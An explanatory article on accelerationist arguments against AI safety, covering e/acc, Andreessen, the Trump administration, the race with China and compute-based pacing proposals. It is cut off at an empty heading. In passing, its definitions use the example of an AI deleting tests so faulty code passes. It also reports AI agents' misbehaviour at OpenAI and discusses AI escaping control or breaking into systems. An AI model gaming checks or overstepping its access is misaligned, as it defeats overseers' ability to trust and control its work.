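# Accelerationist arguments against AI safety: the race with China, the benefits of speed and the claim that markets will solve alignment

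## Who argues for faster AI development, and against what

Accelerationism is the view that developers should build artificial intelligence as fast as they can and that restrictions meant to make it safer do more harm than good. Its opponents want companies to slow down, or to meet safety conditions before going further, because they think advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale, including human extinction. The dispute began among philosophers and internet writers and had reached the White House by September 2026. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three of the leading American AI companies, had called for a slower pace, and two days later President Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

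### Some terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system to make a faulty program pass its tests. An aligned system would fix the program, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, which satisfies the literal request but leaves the program faulty.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but stopped being one long ago. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, which in practice means chips and electricity. Training a single large model can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

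Pacing means deliberately developing frontier capabilities at less than full speed, without stopping. A company is pacing if it has the chips and staff to start training its next model in March but waits until May to finish testing the current one.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. If a criminal uses a cheap AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears a cost that neither the model's seller nor its buyer took into account.

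### From Nick Land to the White House

The British philosopher Nick Land, working at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism as an autonomous force that remakes society and would end in machines that surpass and eliminate humanity. He wanted to intensify the process where others wanted to resist it. (Other writers have used the word accelerationism for a left-wing theory of automation, and violent extremists on the far right use it for a doctrine of hastening social collapse. Neither has a part in the AI dispute.)

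Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, adopted Land's picture of capitalism but predicted a happier ending. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, an anonymous Twitter user called "Beff Jezos" announced the movement in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a "shitpost". Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a jab at effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good and often regard AI as a threat to human survival. In a transcript of an online discussion, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalls that the founders bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and, more broadly, "those that seek to control our lives".

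Two months after the announcement, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue from physics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism all come out of this tendency. They also argue that regulators work from a crude model of a system too complex to steer, and that rules reduce the variety of things people try, so it is better to let the market find uses for a new technology. They credit Land with the idea that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Verdon counts himself among the members who expect minds to move into machines to spread beyond Earth.

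Few people outside a small group on Twitter had reason to care about these arguments before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the alarm that followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. The first thousand or so signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. In May leading figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a risk of extinction from AI. The New Atlantis describes e/acc as a reaction to the odd sight of technologists worrying about their own product before it had done demonstrable harm.

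Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the reaction money and a much larger audience. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that expecting it to develop murderous goals of its own is a category error. He compared the calls for regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers profited from. In his comparison, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from rules that keep start-ups out. He feared regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors. His example is the American banking reform of 2010, after which, he says, the banks that had been too big to fail grew even larger.

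In October of the same year, Andreessen (2023) went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that an AI system could have prevented had it existed "a form of murder". Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he added that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the economic value it generates, while the rest goes to society. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names for what he described as a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation against technology. He named Beff Jezos, bayeslord and Nick Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

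From 2025, government officials made similar arguments. The most prominent was David Sacks, a technology investor who became Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. He had a major role in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, a programme of investment and deregulation (PYMNTS). That August, Sacks argued that events had refuted the "doomers". He said they had expected one model to start improving itself and leave the others behind, but the top models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking each other (summarised in Fortune, 2025). In October he repeated Andreessen's bootlegger charge, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*). By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose the AI race (Fortune,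 2026). None of these arguments depends on e/acc's ideas about thermodynamics.

### Four groups and what they oppose

Proposals to restrain AI vary in how much they would restrict development. A pause temporarily stops the training of more powerful models. Licensing requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. Pacing slows the work without stopping it. Safety research, the study of how to align and test AI systems, does not by itself restrict developers. Most accelerationists say they reject a pause but want safety research. Critics tend to treat at least four groups of accelerationists as one.

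E/acc believers have the broadest objection. They regard speed as good in itself and distrust any control from above, so they object to a pause, a licence or a slower pace. But bayeslord has complained about people who think e/acc is against alignment work, and wrote that "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". This may overstate their support for alignment work, because "reliability engineering" suggests ordinary work to make a product function, a smaller task than the one most alignment researchers think they face. The founding text by Jezos and bayeslord also proposes no safety work and recommends "faith in the dynamical adaptation process". That suggests indifference to safety research rather than a wish to stop it.

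Technology investors and executives mostly object to rules that would raise costs or shut out newcomers. Andreessen wants large companies, start-ups and open-source projects (which publish their software for anyone to use) to be free to build as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open source. He accepts one of the usual warnings about AI, that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. In response, he proposes enforcing existing law and having governments and companies use AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which is a kind of safety work. But he dismisses AI safety as a profession, saying its members "are paid to be doomers", and of the people discussed here he comes closest to opposing safety research itself. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen examines everyone's motives except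 his own, although he grows richer when AI succeeds.

Investors are particularly scornful of licensing. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI". The DMV is the American office that issues driving licences and is known for its long queues.

The industry as a whole is not accelerationist, though. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk all backed a slowdown in September 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from two months earlier, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to build the means of pacing development. Accelerationists again answer with the bootlegger argument. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives'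 concerns as overblown or self-serving.

Officials who want to beat China oppose anything that would let it catch up, most clearly a pause but also pacing. They don't necessarily oppose all controls. In the same remarks in which he rejected a slowdown, Trump said "we can put guardrails". Some people in this camp want more control than any e/acc believer would tolerate, because a state will want to guard a technology that decides the balance of power. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes a public quarrel in June over whether national security concerns outweigh the need to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones. Sacks took the companies' side and warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models would undercut the president's strategy.

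The economists and philosophers who think delay does too much harm are the quietest group. They draw partly on "progress studies", a movement that grew out of a 2019 article by the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Its followers try to find and remove institutional obstacles to innovation in fields such as clean energy, housing and scientific research. People who apply this thinking to AI weigh the losses from delay, such as uncured diseases and forgone income, against the risk the delay would remove. Their conclusion depends on the numbers, but they will usually oppose an open-ended pause. They have no objection in principle to a short delay that makes AI much safer, and they have good reason to want safety research, which is cheap compared with the sums at stake.

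The groups overlap. Sacks belongs to two of them, and Andreessen is an investor who put e/acc's founders on his list of saints.

### Three arguments that do not need each other

Accelerationists give three main reasons for their view:

- The China argument is that if American developers slow down, Chinese developers will not, and the lead in a technology of great economic and military importance will pass to an authoritarian state.
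- The benefits argument is that AI will save so many lives and create so much wealth that the cost of delay exceeds the risk that delay would avoid.
- The market argument is that competition, by punishing products that fail or harm their users, will produce safe AI without a deliberate brake (e/acc's evolutionary theory is a more sweeping version of the same idea).

Andreessen used all of these arguments in a single essay, but their premises are quite different. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' statements by what the experts expect AI to do. One of its categories, the "dominance doctrine", is the China argument in its strongest form, and it includes no claim about markets or medicine. The doctrine predicts that AI systems will at some point take over most of the work of AI research, after which even a small lead will grow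 until nobody can close it. The leader will then use its AI to develop weapons and become able to disarm every rival with little loss to itself. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can keep such a system under control. People who doubt this but share the other expectations fear extinction instead.

Amodei accepts the premise about China but rejects the one about markets. Amadori and colleagues quote him as writing that AI companies in democracies must have better models than China's "if we want to prevail". But in November 2025 he told 60 Minutes that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with leaving AI companies to govern themselves and preferred "responsible and thoughtful regulation", as Fortune reported. His later support for pacing shows that concern about China does not necessarily lead someone to favour faster development.

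The China and market arguments can also conflict. Sacks said that the top models cluster together and that companies keep overtaking one another, which implies that leads do not last. That is reassuring for people worried about a single runaway system, but hard to reconcile with the claim that a lead of a few months over China could become permanent. A more modest argument, that the leading country gains ordinary economic and military strength and more say over how the rest of the world uses AI, is compatible with short-lived leads, but it makes losing a few months much less serious.

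The benefits argument does not depend on the other two. It would apply even if China were not developing AI, and a cancer drug that an AI system discovers in Shanghai saves patients as well as one discovered in San Francisco. It is also compatible with strict safety rules, as long as they do not take too long to satisfy. But it does depend on an estimate of how dangerous AI is. The China argument depends less on such an estimate, because a government may think AI very dangerous and race for that very reason, to avoid leaving it in a rival's hands. An enforceable agreement between Washington and Beijing to slow down together would remove most of the case for racing, but the benefits argument would still apply because patients would still be waiting for new drugs.

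## The case that slowing down hands the lead to China

The Trump administration has built its AI policy on the China argument, and many people who want stricter safety rules accept parts of it. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it decisive economic or military power.
2. China is close behind the United States and will not stop.
3. A slowdown binds only those who accept it, so if American companies slow down, China will catch up or overtake them.
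4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk that comes from American haste.

Anyone who accepts all four premises should oppose a slowdown long enough to lose the lead. People who accept them disagree about whether they should also oppose a short slowdown, or a safety rule that causes a delay of a few weeks.

### The defence of each premise

AI already matters to national power. Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much harm AI could do to computer security, including in banking and critical infrastructure. He concludes that AI models are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

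The claim that a lead in AI would give a country decisive power goes much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended it in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His reasoning follows the dominance doctrine but adds figures. He argued that AI systems would take over AI research within a few years and then do decades of weapons research in a few more. He compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army in about a hundred hours of ground fighting and lost few soldiers. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a technological lead of twenty or thirty years. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could give as large an advantage. But the comparison leaves out production. The coalition already had its stealth aircraft and guided bombs, and crews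 who knew how to use them, whereas a country with a brilliant weapon design still has to build the weapon.

Even critics of the race with China accept that it would continue if America stopped alone. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, attacks most of the argument for racing but grants that the United States "cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues". China may already lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says it does, citing three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese model. He worries that developing countries are coming to depend on Chinese technology.

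It is much less certain whether China would keep going if America offered to slow down together. Chinese companies have kept building AI while American companies did the same, but this is weak evidence of what Beijing would do if Washington proposed terms that both sides could verify.

The third premise rests on the difficulty of checking compliance. An American law applies to a company in San Francisco but not to one in Hangzhou, and a treaty helps only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they cannot easily tell from above whether a data centre is training a frontier model or streaming films. Amodei, who wants international coordination, concedes that verification would be hard.

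Still, Washington can slow China without China's consent, above all by refusing to sell it advanced chips. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen "their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities", and that the administration would block such efforts "full stop" (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). The more export controls hold China back, the more time American companies can spend on safety without losing their lead.

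Vance also gives the usual reason to fear a Chinese lead, which is that an authoritarian government would use AI to watch its own people and threaten others. Amodei has a stronger argument, because it works whether or not AI proves hard to control. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". He argues that if AI is hard to control, Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they manage to control it, their government will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

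This makes a Chinese lead look bad, but the premise is a comparison, and a little arithmetic shows what it requires. Let C be the harm of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, and L the harm of a Chinese lead. Suppose that a slowdown lowers the probability of the catastrophe by r and raises the probability of a Chinese lead by s. Then slowing down does more harm than good when

s × L > r × C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown cuts the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raises the chance of a Chinese lead by 20. Racing is then the better choice only if a Chinese lead is more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who takes the catastrophe to be human extinction may well think a Chinese lead is not that bad. But someone who agrees with Amodei that Chinese developers would take the same risks will think a slowdown reduces the risk only slightly, because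 American caution would prevent only the catastrophes that American companies would have caused. The length of the slowdown matters too, because a month's delay might barely raise the chance of a Chinese lead.

### Three views of how much America can slow down

Some people treat any restriction as a loss. Vance took this view in Paris, telling the assembled governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). He also said the United States had every component it needed, from chip design to applications, and that as the leader in AI it "plans to keep it that way" (Boston Global Forum, *Four Pillars Roundup*).

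Five months later the administration turned the speech into a programme with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens with a statement in which Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the White House's (2025) announcement of the plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) lists the plan's three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan is less hostile to safety work than Vance's speech. It recommends research into how AI systems work inside and how to control them, as well as government testing of frontier models for threats to national security, neither of which would require a company to wait.

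The plan's language doesn't distinguish restrictions that would slow AI development a lot from those that would slow it a little. If the lead is all that matters, even a one-day delay is bad, and a longer one is worse. This is consistent for someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. Trump wrote in September 2026 that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). That belief sets r to zero in the inequality above, so any slowdown that helps China at all is a mistake. People who think the danger is real, even if small, have to ask how much a given delay would improve safety.

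Aschenbrenner thought the danger of misaligned AI was very real, and he wanted to race partly for that reason. He expected the most dangerous period to come when AI systems were improving themselves quickly and researchers needed time to make sure they were aligned. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be in front, whereas a country two months ahead could hardly stop at all. So he wanted America to build the largest lead it could and use part of it for safety work when safety mattered most. He also wanted much tighter security at the laboratories, because China could erase the lead by stealing the models or the methods behind them.

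Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the people in charge being willing to use their lead to pause. They would have won that lead by going fast, they would be close to their goal, and they could not be sure how far behind China was. Each of these would be a reason to put off the pause. His answer was that the American government should take over the final stage of development, which would at least remove the competition between American companies, though it would not reduce the fear of China.

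Amodei would also use the lead to slow down, but he would start now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He argues that this would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". Bauschard summarises the condition: democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Under Amodei's own rule, a six-month lead would allow a delay of less than six months, and a two-week lead would allow almost none.

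Leavy thinks even this would sacrifice too much. He sees two ways to win: owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. In his view, Amodei's plan threatens both, because it slows work on superintelligence and requires someone to stay in charge of each model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once strangers have downloaded it. The point about open models is good, but it is an objection to the kind of control Amodei wants. A slower pace alone would not stop an American company from publishing its weights.

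### The argument in Washington

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wanted America to stay ahead of China in AI, but they used that goal to argue for different policies when the White House asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan in early 2025. OpenAI said the American lead was narrow and shrinking, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled investors that January. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material, which it said Chinese developers would use in any case. Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, complained that export controls on chips could put American suppliers at a disadvantage. Anthropic wanted those controls tightened, and it wanted the government to test powerful models for security risks.

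The argument had less success in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, said that a patchwork of state rules would hold American companies back in the race with China. Opponents objected that the bill did not replace the state rules with federal ones, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Parekh (2026) recalls in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei was among those who fought it. Trump later signed an executive order to curtail state AI laws, but the states kept passing them.

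The ban shows how loosely people can apply the China argument. Many state laws dealt with deepfakes or the use of AI in hiring. Whatever their merits, these laws probably would not have delayed the training of a frontier model by even a week. A law that required a developer to hold back a dangerous model could cause a delay, but the ban treated both kinds of law alike.

By September 2026 the administration was at odds with the heads of leading AI companies. Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him. The next day a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that America was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he also thought winning would help to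 deal with the risks, though he didn't explain how. He may have had Aschenbrenner's idea in mind, or he may simply have been confident that an American AI would be safe.

On Monday Trump went further, writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) links these posts to a theory already popular among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley that somebody has manufactured the panic. Sacks, for instance, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials.

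Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but it fits badly with the bootlegger charge that Sacks and Andreessen make. If strict rules would ruin Anthropic and OpenAI, their support for such rules is better evidence of sincerity than of greed. Altman accepted that pacing had a downside but said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He wanted Washington to help with the Chinese side of the problem by arranging international coordination.

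The administration had also imposed restrictions of its own. According to ABC News, it had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and Trump boasted of having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In September he objected specifically to a general slowdown and to rules that would limit the president's freedom to decide case by case.

On 29 September, about two weeks after those posts, Trump and the heads of the industry signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that they agreed to establish:

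- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and any tendency to break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

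The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also compared the accord to a constitution. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks, who was advising Trump but had not signed, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

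None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train its next model, which is why an administration that had just rejected pacing could support the accord. The accord might still slow American companies in practice. If an auditor found a serious fault in a model that was weeks ahead of its Chinese rival, the company would have to choose between fixing the fault and keeping its lead, and the accord has no rule for making that choice.

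### A lead in what?

Trump, Vance and Amodei all speak of leading in AI as if there were a single race with a finishing line. Bauschard asks what they mean by leading. A country can lead in the benchmark scores of its best model, in cyberattack or cyberdefence, in robotics, or in getting AI into ordinary use, without leading in all of them. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals. The lead might also be brief, if an American company releases the best model in September and a Chinese company releases a better one in October.

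A better model also does not by itself give a country power over others. Drones, to use Amodei's example, need minerals, factories, engineers, trained units and a way to move them to the battlefield, none of which a higher benchmark score supplies. Bauschard, borrowing a term from competitive debating, calls Amodei's reasoning "an incomplete link chain". But he says a lead would matter if China had a system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect the attack, counter it or recover from it. That danger comes from a gap in one specific capability, and better defences might close it more cheaply than a faster race.

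Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient tool of the state. This is not quite fair, because Amodei expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks and warns of military domination "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard also gives a better version of the objection, which is that if AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, alliances and supply lines unimportant, Americans have no guarantee of controlling their own AI either.

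Aschenbrenner has the fullest answer to these questions. He thinks the lead that matters is in AI systems that can do AI research, measures it in months or years, and expects it to become military power by making weapons research much faster. Each part of that answer may be wrong, but it can be checked, unlike the claim that "whoever wins AI wins." Who is ahead, and by how much, also depends on the measure. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts US AI compute at about nine times China's, while Leavy looks at open-weight models and puts China ahead.

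## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would cost it

Whether a slowdown would end America's lead depends on how long the lead is and how fast China would close it while American companies held back. Several research groups measure the lead, but China's speed during an American slowdown is much harder to know because no such slowdown has happened.

### The lead in months

The usual way to measure the American lead is to test a new Chinese model and look up when an American model first did as well. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. The strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When its weights were published on 4 November 2026, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more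 days had passed without a better open model. A lag measured this way drops with each strong Chinese release, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind when they came out.

Kimi K3.1 Pro looks much further behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another combined score, from the research group Epoch AI. In a reply to Abu Baker in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), the forum user StanislavKrym pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed Kimi's score on 23 April, six months to the day before Moonshot first released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same model was therefore about two months behind on one index and six on the other. Epoch AI put the average lag for the best open-weight models in early 2026 at four months.

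The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, so public benchmarks may make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the length of the tasks models can complete, and put the lag at about 4.4 months. By its estimate, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in a little under a year.

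The gap in cybersecurity matters more to a defence ministry than an average gap over many subjects. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported for Epoch AI in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was roughly unchanged. Kimi did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks that the institute built for testing attacks.

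The estimates range from about two to ten months. None of them covers unreleased models, as Raschka notes, and American companies use such models in their own research. So the lead that Aschenbrenner cares about, in AI that can do AI research, could be longer or shorter than any of these estimates. Still, even the lowest estimate leaves room for a short delay under Amodei's rule that a slowdown must be shorter than the lead. Abu Baker concludes that a one-month American slowdown wouldn't risk the lead and would need only the main American companies to coordinate. A six-month delay would use up the whole lead by several estimates and more than half of it by the longest.

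### The lead in chips

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the real American advantage is in compute, where he sees a lead of several years. He considers months of progress the wrong measure of the lead.

His ratio of nine to one is near the top of the range of estimates. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly seven to one. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution also uses a factor of seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) gave shares of 77% and 12%, a little over six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at ten to one and growing.

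A count of chips by country also doesn't show who uses them. Chinese companies can rent American chips through the cloud, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that no rule caps how much they rent and that providers don't publish the figure. If, for illustration, Chinese companies rented 5% of American compute, then on Parrack's figures America would have 8.55 units left and China would have 1.45, so the ratio would fall from nine to about six. This is a serious gap in the data, but Washington could close it, since the chips are on the premises of companies it regulates.

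### What Parrack thinks America can afford

Parrack considers a form of pacing that would slow only research, for example by capping the compute companies use for it, while they continue to sell AI to customers. He assumes this would help safety and examines only its effect on national security.

No American company has all of the country's chips, so he compares single laboratories. A leading American one has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. It doesn't do research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack's estimate is about 1.9 times as fast, if the two have equally capable models. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which gives a simple way to see what the American laboratory could spare. Assume that both laboratories normally put the same share of their compute into research:

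- To match the Chinese laboratory's speed, the American one needs the same amount of research compute, which is 1/3.5, or about 29%, of its usual research budget. It could move the other 71% to safety, security or customers.
- To stay ahead, it could spend twice as much as the Chinese laboratory. That would take 57% of its research budget, make it about 1.4 times as fast and leave 43% for other uses.

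A more detailed proposal is close to the first of these. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an example company that spends 64% of its compute on making its models more capable. They propose cutting that to 19% and giving most of the rest to customers, with smaller amounts for safety research and filters against misuse. This is a 3.4-fold cut, almost exactly the advantage that Parrack attributes to an American laboratory. If he is right, the company would do research at about the Chinese speed and keep its existing lead.

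Larsen and Dean estimate that a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", the stage at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, by about a year. That is longer than any measured American lead, but the delay is relative to an uncapped America, so China would not necessarily gain a year on America. On Parrack's figures, the two countries would advance at similar speeds.

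Parrack argues that America could also use its chips to run more AI. Even if American and Chinese models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. He thinks the advantage could be larger still. If America has nine units of compute and China has one, and each puts half a unit into research, America has 8.5 units left to run AI and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

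The arithmetic is sound, but having more systems helps only if many copies can do the job. Nine times as many systems could search nine times as much software for security flaws, yet they might not help against an attack that none of them could detect. So the argument works well for ordinary economic strength and much of cyberdefence, and less well if Aschenbrenner is right that a modest gap in capability can decide a war.

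Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow development. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But training runs fail at careful companies too, and one company's setbacks don't show that pacing would speed up the whole industry.

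The best evidence against Parrack is from recent years. America has had far more compute than China for years, and if that made its research nearly twice as fast, its lead should have grown. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, is surprised that closed models have not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. One explanation is that following is easier than leading. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that a new trick helps a laboratory with few chips catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than its rivals with more chips. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute is still a tenfold gap. Copying the leader does help the follower more, because the leader has nobody to copy.

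### Three ways the plan could go wrong

One of three objections Parrack raises to his own argument is that China might pool its compute in a single project while American companies stay divided. The comparison between single laboratories would then no longer apply. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, an American company would need more than a ninth of the American total to have more than a fully pooled China.

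China could hardly put every chip into one project, since many are in use serving customers, but it wouldn't need to. RAND notes that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with a much smaller total can still carry out a few very large training runs. If America were pacing itself, it would have to set its research budget by the size of the pooled project instead of the largest Chinese company, which would leave less for safety. Pooling American compute as well would restore the advantage, and Aschenbrenner's government takeover would be one way to do it, but that would be a far bigger step than a cap.

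Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown, but the figures on Chinese manufacturing are reassuring. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and a shortage of it limits Huawei, the main Chinese maker. Epoch AI expects Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia's chips would then supply about 99 times as much computing power as Huawei's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its chips would still supply only about 11% as much as Nvidia's.

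American policy is the weaker point, because Washington could give away years of advantage through chip exports, with or without a slowdown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The length of a slowdown also matters. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects China to make chips in large numbers by the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre and by the late 2030s if it becomes strict. A slowdown of a few months or a year would end long before then, but one that lasted a decade would have to hold up after China no longer depended on American chips.

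Parrack's last objection is that America might lose the lead by accident. Two good indices differ by four months on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, so a government that tried to stay exactly one month ahead could fall behind without noticing. Chinese companies may also have better models that they haven't released. A compute cap has an advantage over a ban here, because the chips stay where they are and a company can turn them back to research. But training a new model takes time, and if AI systems were by then speeding up research, each lost month would set America back further than the one before. The sensible response is to keep a margin, for instance by spending twice what China spends. Someone who fears an accident above all would want a larger margin, but spending 3.5 times as much as China would leave no room for pacing.

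### How a lead leaks away

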